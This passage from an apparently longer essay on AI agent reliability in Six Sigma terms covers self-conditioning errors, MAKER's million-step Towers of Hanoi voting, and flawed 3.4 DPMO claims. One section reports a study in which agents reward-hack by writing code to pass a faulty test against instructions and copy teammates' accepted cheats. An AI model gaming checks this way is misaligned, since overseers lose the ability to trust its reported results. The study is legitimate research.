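At 3.4 DPMO, an agent can run about 204,000 steps with a 50 percent chance of success, 65,600 with an 80 percent chance, and 2,950 with a 99 percent chance. A user who accepts failure in half of all runs instead of one in a hundred can therefore assign tasks 69 times longer, so a task length means little unless the success rate is given with it.

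Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and drew the hopeful conclusion that the length of task an agent can complete could grow quickly even while benchmarks of short tasks show almost no progress. Raising an agent's accuracy from 90.0 to 90.1 percent per step adds less than a tenth of a step to the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Raising it from 99.8 to 99.9 percent adds nearly 350 steps, which doubles the length.

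### Adding one word at a time

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the error rate stays constant. They wanted a task in which neither planning nor missing knowledge could cause a failure, so they gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

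The experiment tested seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and ran the task 100 times on each. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, more than half of the runs contained an error within 15 turns.

A constant error rate could also cause such a fall. At 4.5 percent per step, or 45,000 DPMO, half of all runs would contain an error after 15 steps. To find out whether the rate was changing, Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that replied 58 instead of 57 and then added 10 to get 68 failed the task but got the last turn right. Accuracy on this measure also fell as the run went on, so the models were making new errors more often.

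The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, without the dictionary, and it fell faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The error rates for looking up and adding, measured separately, would have predicted a much more accurate running sum than the models achieved. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify an agent by testing its operations one by one, as a factory might.

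### Errors planted in the history

At later turns, the conversation is longer and usually contains more mistakes. Ordinary runs can't separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes. Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format, whose error rate they chose, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even after a history with no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect under the same conditions. Planted errors lowered accuracy further in both large and small models, and the drop grew with the number of errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a language model to produce the most likely continuation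 of a text, and a transcript full of wrong sums probably continues with more wrong sums.

Self-conditioning breaks the assumption of independence because one mistake makes the next more likely. It begins only after an error, so it can't change the chance of finishing a run with no errors. It therefore affects the success rate only on tasks that can survive a mistake or two. It also raises the DPMO of long runs by adding errors that follow from earlier ones, so an evaluator who puts that DPMO into the yield formula will expect too few error-free runs.

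The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The training may reward succeeding at the task over continuing the text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help the model start each turn afresh. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

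Other remedies had mixed results. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it. Majority voting helped only slightly, though it does much better in the Towers of Hanoi system that the next section describes. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well because it removed old mistakes from the context. But the running sum suits this remedy unusually well, since the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

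Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning outside the toy task. They read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that something like it was involved in roughly 20 percent of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). They acknowledge that these judgements are rough. An agent that keeps repeating a failed search may be reacting to its own earlier failures, or it may be unable to find the answer. Only an experiment that plants the errors can distinguish these explanations.

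### How far the models of 2025 got in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also put many words into a single message, asked for the sum, and searched for the largest number of words at which a model was right at least 80 percent of the time. The models that had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning, couldn't get past six words. Thinking models went much further:

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied DPMO | Implied steps at 99% success |
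|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 103 | 98 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 516 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 581 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1,860 | 5 |

Only the step counts were measured. The implied DPMO is calculated as (1 − 0.8^(1/n)) × 1,000,000, which assumes that each lookup and addition fails independently at the same rate and that any uncorrected error makes the sum wrong. A thinking model may catch some of its mistakes before it answers, so the figure covers only the errors that remain. It is also imprecise because Sinha and colleagues used only 20 to 50 samples for each frontier model. If GPT-5 got 40 out of 50 sums right, its true success rate could plausibly be between 67 and 89 percent, which would put the implied DPMO between about 55 and 185.

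The last column depends even more on the same assumptions, because it extrapolates from 80 percent success to 99 percent. If they hold, a user who needed 99 percent reliability could rely on GPT-5 for fewer than a hundred additions. In practice, an agent that can run code would write a short program to do the sum, with an error rate close to zero. The experiment measures what a model can do without tools, so it is useful for comparing models but gives a poor estimate of how often an agent with tools would make mistakes.

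These results also weaken LeCun's conclusion, but his algebra still holds, since it allows very long correct outputs when the per-token error rate e is small enough. GPT-5 is autoregressive and presumably writes several tokens for each addition, so its rate of uncorrected errors per token must be lower than 103 per million. By 2025, training had made e small, or had taught models to correct themselves, without the major redesign he thought necessary.

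### Tests of the constant rate in 2026

Nobody seems to have published running-sum results for the frontier models of 2026, which would very probably get further. But on other tasks, researchers have tested whether each step fails at the same rate, mostly with somewhat older models, and the results vary a good deal.

The assumption that each step fails at the same rate sometimes holds. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) studied long additions and found that some models make errors at certain awkward carries as if each one had the same independent chance of going wrong. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the Towers of Hanoi system's error rate also stayed stable as the puzzle grew. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on four kinds of task, and a constant rate fitted better than the two alternative curves in 28 of the 36 combinations.

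Within Mittal's long runs, though, the share of correct steps fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. Earlier errors carrying forward may explain the drop, rather than more frequent new ones. A model that had gone wrong rarely recovered, and one wrong account balance can make every later balance wrong too. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each update separately from the total.

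Mittal's projections also show the danger of relying on a single average rate. Mittal projects 42 percent success on eight-step tasks from a mean reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 2 percent. The projection presumably averages over many models and tasks, some of which were nearly perfect, and no single error rate could reproduce it.

An error rate may rise only because the later steps are harder. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records. The model had to number the records, add two figures in each, and flag any record whose code had appeared before. The rate of first errors in spotting repeats rose from about 1,900 per million steps before step 200 to 11,000 after it, while the numbering never failed in 8,000 steps. But some records repeated a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and those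 could only come late in the ledger. For repeats over shorter distances, the model did no worse after step 200 than before. However, it wrongly flagged new records as repeats much more often after step 200, perhaps because it had more codes to confuse them with.

Serval's experiment also shows how much a defect count depends on whether an evaluator counts new mistakes or their consequences. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs and rarely recovered. On one of the two computers used, first errors occurred at a rate of 7,100 per million steps, but 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had a wrong number, or 634,000 per million. The lower rate estimates how often the model makes a new mistake, but anyone who has to use the ledger needs the higher one. In a separate test, Serval planted a wrong number in the history, and it persisted in all 20 runs.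 When a reminder of the correct count came before each message, the model recovered within two steps every time.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) found the same thing in long data-analysis tasks. The largest class of errors specific to long tasks was turns in which the model's work was locally correct but relied on an earlier wrong result. Treating each of those turns as a separate defect would count one mistake many times, as IPC's inspectors do when a single misplaced chip spoils a row of joints.

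Some agents do much better than the formula predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on jobs that require a series of requests to other software, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. They measured how often each model passed each subtask on its own, then multiplied those rates to predict success on chains of up to 20 subtasks. The prediction was almost exactly right for chains of two. For chains of 20, the predicted success rate was 41 percent and the actual rate was 74 percent (leaving out two groups of tasks with many chains that no model ever passed).

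Part of that gap comes from the grading. A chain's grade depends on its final result and only some of the earlier ones. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains took a median of 14 tool calls, so the models evidently didn't have to do everything the prediction assumed. The rest probably comes from correlation, since a model that gets through the early part of a job tends to get through the later part too. Wan and colleagues can't say how much each contributes. They found that 77 percent of the failed runs had put the software into the correct final state and only got the final answer wrong. Nearly all of these runs were in two of the nine simulated settings, so these failures were concentrated in a few hard places rather than spread evenly along the chain.

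*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for some models. Given Qwen3 30B's success rate on short tasks, a constant failure rate per step predicts 33 percent success on tasks about four times as long, but the model succeeded on only 22 percent. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, because agents tend to persist in a mistake. But if errors only cluster in the same runs, more of the other runs are error-free, as the invoice agent showed. A faster decline is easier to explain if the steps in longer tasks are harder, or if agents become less able to recover from mistakes as tasks grow. The decline was also not general. Average success across all ten models fell from 76 percent on short tasks to about 50 percent on long ones, then rose slightly on the longest.

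Newer models still do worse on longer tasks, at least in some kinds of work. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asked models to write code for 3D scenes in which one event causes the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on scenes with 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These scores measure quality rather than passes and failures, so they have no DPMO equivalent, but they suggest that an error rate depends on the system around a model as well as the model itself.

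### Faults that spread between agents

In the running-sum experiment, errors in a model's own history led it to make more errors. Agents that work in teams also read one another's work, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether faults spread from one agent to another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

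Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent that wrote code just to pass the faulty test therefore broke a stated requirement. That makes the cheat a defect in the ordinary sense, though not a slip like a wrong sum. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

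Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent then cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. If each submission is one opportunity, the same model under the same rule had a DPMO of about 40,000 or 940,000, depending on what it had seen its teammates do.

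When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. This may be partly because the rejected code showed them how to pass the test. The acceptance label also had an effect by itself, since adding a single line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 percent to 68 percent.

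Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. The spread depends heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on another problem. It also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

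For a team of 16 agents that each cheat 7 percent of the time, independently, the yield formula gives a 31 percent chance that nobody cheats. If cheating spreads, that figure can be wrong in either direction. A team may stay clean if nobody starts, but cheating may spread through it once one cheat is accepted, and the average defect rate over many teams describes neither outcome. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how readily cheating spreads than of how often it would start in real use.

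Warnings from honest agents were effective at reducing cheating if they came early. In teams of seven where one teammate had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat without a warning. After one warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, only 2 did. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated even after a warning.

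## A million moves in the Towers of Hanoi without an error

In Vaid's teams, cheating spread because agents could read one another's work, and in the running-sum experiment a model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. An engineer can prevent both effects by starting a fresh call to the model at every step and showing it only what that step needs. In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin took this idea to its extreme with a system named MAKER. They report in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that MAKER made more than a million moves in a row in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error.

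The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a set of disks on the first, stacked from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575.

This puzzle suits the Six Sigma arithmetic unusually well. Each position has one correct next move, a program can check it, and the run succeeds only if every move is right. Each move counts as one opportunity for a defect, so there is no dispute over what to count, as there can be with the leads and vias on a circuit board.

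At six sigma quality, the chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle would be

(1 − 0.0000034)^1,048,575 ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percent. For a 95 percent chance of finishing, the task-length formula allows about 0.05 wrong moves per million, which is some seventy times stricter than six sigma.

Language models on their own fell far short of a million correct moves. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the laboratory's own account of the project, cites an Apple study in which reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. Even when making one move at a time, the best models that Meyerson and colleagues considered for MAKER got about one move in a thousand wrong. MAKER had to reduce the error rate from about 1,000 per million moves to below 0.05.

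### One call, one move

Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt gives the rules of the puzzle, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but nothing earlier. Under the strategy, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve that disk. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model replies with its move and the position that results, and ordinary code copies both into the next prompt.

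MAKER requests the same move several times, in separate calls that don't include one another's answers, and counts the votes for each answer. It accepts an answer once that answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

The software discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format before it reaches the tally, and asks again, whereas programmers usually try to recover the answer from a badly formatted reply. Meyerson and colleagues suspected that a model that gets the format wrong has probably made a mistake in the puzzle too, and a new call costs little when it covers only one move.

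### How large a lead is enough

Let p be the chance that a single vote is correct, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree. The voting is then between two answers and ends when one leads by k votes.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is

p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w

Now reverse every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins, and the probability is

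p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k)

The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every way for the right answer to win has a mirror image of this kind, so the odds of the right answer winning are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. As a probability,

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

A task of s moves succeeds if the right answer wins every time, so its chance of success is this probability raised to the power s. Setting the result equal to a target t and solving for k gives

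k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

rounded up to a whole number. With one error in 1,000 calls, a million moves and a 95 percent target, the formula gives 2.4, so MAKER needs a lead of three. The table shows how sharply the result depends on k when p is 0.999.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong moves per million | Chance of finishing 20 disks | Longest task at 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | practically none | 51 moves |
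| 2 | 1.0 | 35% | 51,000 moves |
| 3 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 51 million moves |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 99.9999% | 51 billion moves |

A lead of two would result in one wrong move per million, which already beats the six sigma target, but nearly two runs in three would still fail.

Each extra vote of lead multiplies the length of task that MAKER can complete by p/(1 − p), which is 999 here, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. It is more sensitive to the model's error rate. For the same million moves, the required lead is four if the model errs once in 100 calls, eight if it errs once in ten, and 42 if it errs four times in ten. At five in ten the method stops working, because each vote is then as likely to go to the wrong answer as to the right one.

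Voting takes a modest number of calls as long as p is high. A race takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, or 3.006 per move in this example, because the first three votes nearly always agree. The whole puzzle takes about 3.15 million calls. The calls for one move can run at the same time, so voting adds little to the running time.

### Voting on longer blocks

An engineer might prefer to have each call make ten or a hundred moves and then vote on the whole block. The trouble is that two replies support each other only if they match on every move. A reply that covers m moves is entirely correct with probability pᵐ, and as m grows, the model has to produce more and more replies for each one that agrees with another. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the cost of the full task as

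cost ≈ c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

where c is the cost of generating one move. The cost rises exponentially with the length of the block.

How quickly the cost rises with block size depends on p. If nine moves in ten are right, blocks of ten moves cost about 2.6 times as much as single moves, and blocks of a hundred cost about 34,000 times as much. If 999 moves in 1,000 are right and k stays at three, blocks of a hundred cost only about 10 percent more than single moves, blocks of a thousand cost 2.7 times as much, and blocks of ten thousand cost 22,000 times as much.

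So with a model as accurate as the one in the experiment, the formula alone is a weak argument for one move per call. It leaves out the cost of resending the instructions with every call, which favours longer blocks. But it also assumes that p stays the same as the block gets longer, and the running-sum results give good reason to doubt that. The better argument for single moves is probably that they keep the context short.

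### The run

Before paying for millions of calls, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of positions. They could do this in bulk because they already knew the correct move for every position. They then combined the error rate with the price and length of the replies to predict the cost of solving the full puzzle with each model.

Among the commercial models compared, gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, had by far the lowest expected cost, although OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never erred and needed only one call per move. The open model gpt-oss-20B looked cheaper still, but the service that hosted it was less reliable than OpenAI's, which matters in a job of millions of calls.

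MAKER then ran the 20-disk puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini and a lead of three, and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

By Wheeler's method for defect-free samples, a million moves without an error support an upper bound of about 4.5 errors per million. That is slightly too high to verify six sigma, let alone the 0.001 per million in the table. The vote tallies are better evidence of a low error rate. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, much as the theory predicts, and every move would also have been correct under a weaker rule that accepted the first answer to get three votes. If the run had succeeded mainly by luck, many more of the votes would have been close.

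The run also had a large hidden factory. If about one reply in a thousand was wrong, the three million or so replies contained roughly 3,000 errors, all of which the voting removed. The DPMO is about 1,000, or a sigma level of 4.6, if each reply counts as an opportunity, and zero if each accepted move does. The rolled throughput yield, which counts a repaired unit as a failure, is zero even though every accepted move was correct.

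### Errors that came in pairs

The formula for k assumes that votes on the same move fail independently. Meyerson and colleagues checked this beforehand by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it got no move wrong both times. This is limited evidence of independence, because at an error rate of one in 1,000, independent votes would produce an average of 0.01 double errors in 10,000 moves. Even if double errors were fifty times more common, the check would more likely than not have found none.

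If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves in the full run. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they counted replies of up to 2,048 tokens and repaired the badly formatted ones.

Discarding suspect replies helped mainly by removing some of the excess double errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, but they were so rare that dropping them barely changed the average error rate. In one overlong reply, at move 539,011, the model treated a disk as movable even though the smallest disk was on top of it. It therefore counted three legal moves instead of the one its instructions described, and it kept going over the problem ("Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think") until it reached the token limit.

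The length and format rules did not catch every error. Move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. To end with a lead of three, at least eight of those votes must have been wrong, so the model's error rate on this move was close to a half. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a race this long would practically never happen.

The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and the sample replies for this move show that the model read one of the lists from the wrong end. It treated disk 14 as the top of a peg whose top disk was disk 2, and moved disk 13 there. Two versions of this mistake competed with the right answer. Both had the same illegal move, but one put disk 13 at the start of the list and the other at the end, so MAKER counted them as different answers.

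That split helped. If ten replies in 18 are right and all the wrong ones agree, the right answer gets a lead of three only about two-thirds of the time. A single move like this could therefore have reduced the chance of a perfect run from 99.9 percent to about 66 percent. (A simple check for illegal moves would have thrown out both wrong answers, but Meyerson and colleagues were testing what the model could do without such help.)

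They found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder for the model than others. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one unlucky wording doesn't cause the same error in every call. This seems sensible, especially since they ran the model at a temperature of 0 or 0.1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at such low settings repeated calls tend to give similar replies. If the model's most likely answer to a prompt is wrong, repeating the prompt will mostly produce the same wrong answer, and a larger k will only make MAKER more likely to accept it.

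### The strategy was in the prompt

Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi to test whether a system made of language models could carry out a very long series of steps. A puzzle with known answers suits this test, though they agree that a few lines of ordinary code solve it perfectly with almost no computation. To the complaint that real tasks usually survive a few errors, they reply that a task with no tolerance for error forces engineers to deal with rare kinds of error they could otherwise overlook, and that some safety-critical systems have no tolerance either.

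Both replies are fair defences of the test, but it is harder to say how far the result carries over to other work, because several features that made the puzzle easy to score also made the voting work. Correct answers matched character for character. The researchers knew the correct move at every step, so they could estimate p and choose k before the run. Nearly all the moves were equally difficult. Each call only proposed a move, so asking three times did no harm. An agent can also vote on a proposed email before sending it, but three drafts will hardly ever match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

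The prompt also contained the strategy, to separate carrying out a plan from devising one, so no call had to work out how to choose the next move. Cognizant describes MAKER as executing a known plan and names planning and generating ideas as the next things to try.

Meyerson and colleagues made a start on having agents find the steps themselves, using the multiplication of large numbers, which is hard for language models without tools. One group of agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, a second group voted on the proposals, a third solved the smallest pieces, and a fourth voted on the solutions. The system then treated each piece as a new problem, down to a fixed depth. All the agents used gpt-4.1-mini. As the number of votes rose, the system improved until it solved every five-digit by five-digit problem in the test and 95 percent of the six-digit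 by six-digit ones, well above what a single call could do.

This goes beyond the puzzle because the agents chose how to break the problem up. But the problem is still arithmetic, with one right answer and standard ways to divide it. The depth was also too small for the experiment to provide much evidence about a million steps.

### Work that is less regular

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reports a test on another long calculation with exact answers, MD5, which turns a text into a short fingerprint, or digest, by scrambling four large numbers over 64 rounds. One model, the driver, had to request 196 operations in the right order and carry the four numbers from each operation to the next. In the most demanding version, a second copy of the model also did the arithmetic, working out each operation three times, and the driver received the majority answer.

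Voting fixed most of the arithmetic errors. The remaining failures came overwhelmingly from the driver, which had no vote to correct it. Its most common new error was to put the four numbers back in the wrong order after a round. Even when Pai and Xian had software correct every arithmetic error as it occurred, runs in which the driver had made an error still failed. MAKER avoids this weakness because each vote covers the new position as well as the move, and ordinary code passes the winning answer to the next step.

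Some of the driver's errors were also far from random. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and none of the successful runs did. A vote among several drivers might not help much if they all tend to skip the same rounds.

On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a digest and 21 of them were correct, a success rate of 62 percent. If every operation had the same chance of going wrong, this would imply about 2,500 errors per million operations. But another 71 runs on the same servers never produced a digest. Some looped or stopped early, and others were development runs that Pai and Xian aborted. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20 percent, so a fair figure lies somewhere between 20 and 62 percent.

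Pai and Xian also found that the driver's success collapsed when it could not see its own earlier reasoning, because it had to keep its place in a long procedure from memory. MAKER can leave out earlier reasoning because the current position and the previous move contain everything the model needs for each call.

Few tasks can be summarized so perfectly. An agent that hands over a half-finished investigation in three hundred words will leave something out. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model the trade-off between this loss and the errors that a growing context causes. They show that if a model's accuracy didn't depend on the length of its context, a single agent would do at least as well as any chain of agents, because handoffs could only lose information. If accuracy falls as the context grows, a chain can do better on long tasks.

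In the simplest version of their model, the error rate rises by a fixed amount with each step that an agent keeps in its context, and the best number of steps per agent is about

√(2 × loss per handoff / rise in error per step)

For illustration, they assume a loss of about 2 percent at each handoff and a rise in the error rate of 0.2 percentage points per step. The best number of steps per agent is then 4.5, and handing over after every step, as MAKER does, would lose too much in handoffs. One step per agent is best only when handoffs lose almost nothing, as with a Towers of Hanoi position but probably not with most office work.

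Anchan and Sen tested the model on a ledger, where an agent had to reconcile transactions one at a time and some entries depended on much earlier ones. They first measured how a single agent's accuracy fell as its context grew and how much a handoff hurt performance. From these measurements they predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at about ten transactions. They then ran both systems on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. The chain did better at every length, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction. They ran nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so they didn't test the predicted crossing point. They also tested only one task with one AI model, and 100 steps is far short of a million. The results still support splitting up long work in a case where the summary was imperfect and the agents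 didn't vote.

Where answers rarely match exactly, a checker may be more useful than a vote. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives a rule for checkers that closely resembles MAKER's rule for votes. Suppose a checker accepts 95 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 95/5, or 19, just as each extra vote of lead multiplies them by p/(1 − p). An agent that starts with an error rate of one step in 1,000 would need four such checks on every step to have a 95 percent chance of finishing a million steps.

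However, the four checkers would have to make their mistakes independently, and Aksu shows that shared causes of error can limit what voting achieves, no matter how many votes are taken. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical treatment of systems in which agents check one another, counts MAKER as a large-scale example of decomposition with cross-checking. But it says the match is only structural, because its theory assumes checks that can certify an answer, while MAKER's votes are repeated samples from the same model.

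## The Six Sigma Agent and its figure of 3.4 defects per million

MAKER voted on moves in a puzzle. In January 2026 researchers at Lyzr, a company that sells software for building AI agents, proposed a similar remedy for office work such as checking invoices and routing support tickets. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, report a system that makes 3.4 defects per million opportunities, compared with 50,000 for a single small model. They take the manufacturing target literally: each small piece of work is one opportunity, and each wrong output is a defect. (They describe the target as defects beyond six standard deviations, which leaves out the assumed drift of 1.5 that produces the number.)

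The design is reasonable. The figure of 3.4 appears to be a calculation rather than a measurement, though, and the calculation is wrong.

### What counts as an atomic action

Patel and colleagues call their unit of work an atomic action, which must be minimal, verifiable and deterministic. An action is minimal if nobody could split it further without losing its sense. It is verifiable if someone who sees the input and the output can determine objectively whether the output is correct. It is deterministic if perfect reasoning would lead from the input to exactly one correct output.

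In one example, the Six Sigma Agent checks a vendor's invoice for $47,832.15 against a contract with 15 line items. It divides the job into eight actions: extracting the invoice lines, reading the contract rates, matching software licences to a catalogue, checking the service hours, the maintenance fees and the tax, adding up the discrepancies, and recommending whether to pay. It finds an overcharge of $234.18.

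The minimality condition still allows the kind of padding that IPC's rules try to prevent. Matching the licences to the catalogue could count as one action or as one action per licence. The system's planner is a language model, so this choice could change from one run to the next.

Support tickets fit the conditions poorly, because defects can't be counted when an action has no agreed right answer. In another example, the system had to decide whether a security problem was "Critical" or "High", and the agents split three to two. Patel and colleagues attribute the frequent disagreements on tickets to "subjective routing decisions", and they list subjective tasks among those that don't suit their method.

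### How the system reaches an answer

The planner arranges the actions in a tree that shows which ones need the results of others. Actions whose inputs are ready can run at the same time. For each action, the system writes a role and instructions and sends them in five separate model calls at a temperature of 0.7, high enough for the replies to vary. The tests used three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude Haiku from Anthropic and Gemini Flash from Google. Because the calls run in parallel, five take only about 47 percent longer than one. Actions that use outside tools need a safeguard so that repeating a request has no further effect. Without it, five agents might each pay the same invoice.

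Office answers vary in wording, so the Six Sigma Agent can't compare replies character by character as MAKER could. Instead, it converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and groups replies whose embeddings are at least 0.85 similar on a scale where identical texts score 1. "$5M" and "$5,000,000" should then count as votes for the same answer. If the largest group holds at least 60 percent of the votes, it wins. Otherwise the system requests four more replies and counts again, up to 13 replies in total. A language model then picks the best-worded and most accurate reply from the winning group, and the system passes it to later actions as a verified fact.

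Drawing up the plan and picking the final reply each depend on a single model call, without a vote. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a bad plan can ruin a task even if every action in it is correct. The final pick matters because embeddings measure similarity of meaning, so two replies with amounts that differ by one digit may well end up in the same group. In Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, most of the remaining failures came from the one component without a vote.

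### Five votes at 5 percent

The case for voting rests on the binomial formula, which gives the chance of a certain number of errors among independent attempts. Suppose each reply is wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, and that wrong replies all agree with one another, which is the worst case. A vote of five then goes wrong if three or more replies are wrong:

P(three wrong) = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.001128

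P(four wrong) = 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.000030

P(five wrong) = 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five replies are wrong, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four. The sum is 0.00116, or 0.116 percent. Five voters that are each wrong one time in 20 therefore produce a wrong majority less often than a single model that is wrong one time in 100 makes a mistake. Adding voters reduces the error quickly, because a wrong majority then requires more simultaneous mistakes.

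This arithmetic is correct and useful. It should also give the other results that Patel and colleagues report, because their appendix on statistical significance states that the DPMO figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". The table compares their figures with the formula's results. The last column shows the results if the voters' errors have a correlation of 0.08, a case discussed later.

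| Votes per action | DPMO reported | DPMO from the formula | DPMO with a correlation of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,158 | 5,065 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 | 4,031 |
| 11 | – | 5.8 | 4,005 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4,001 |

For 13 votes, the formula gives 1.0 defects per million, about a third of the paper's figure of 3.4. Thirteen is the smallest number of votes that meets the Six Sigma target of 3.4 when each reply is wrong 5 percent of the time. Most likely, someone worked out that number of votes and then entered the target as the result.

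Other signs suggest that the figure was calculated rather than observed. Patel and colleagues report the same 3.4 DPMO for invoices, support tickets and contracts, although the agents disagreed nearly twice as often about contracts as about invoices. They report an error rate of 5.0 percent both before and after splitting tasks into atomic actions, although smaller tasks should be easier. They list the success rate of whole workflows among their measures but give no results for it. They describe every comparison as statistically significant but never state how many actions they tested. A rate of 3.4 per million is one defect in about 294,000 actions, so observing it would require testing at least that many actions in each of the three kinds of work.

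Patel and colleagues also miscalculate how long a workflow could be at 3.4 DPMO. They give 29,400 actions for a 99.99 percent chance of success and 294,000 for a 99.9 percent chance. Both figures are a thousand times too high, and the correct ones are 29 and 294. They conclude that six sigma actions would permit "arbitrarily complex workflows", but a workflow that had to succeed 99.99 percent of the time could process only three invoices and part of a fourth.

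They also overstate how many votes accurate models need to reach the target. When 1 percent of replies are wrong, they call for nine votes, but by the formula seven are enough. At 2 percent, they call for eleven, but nine are enough.

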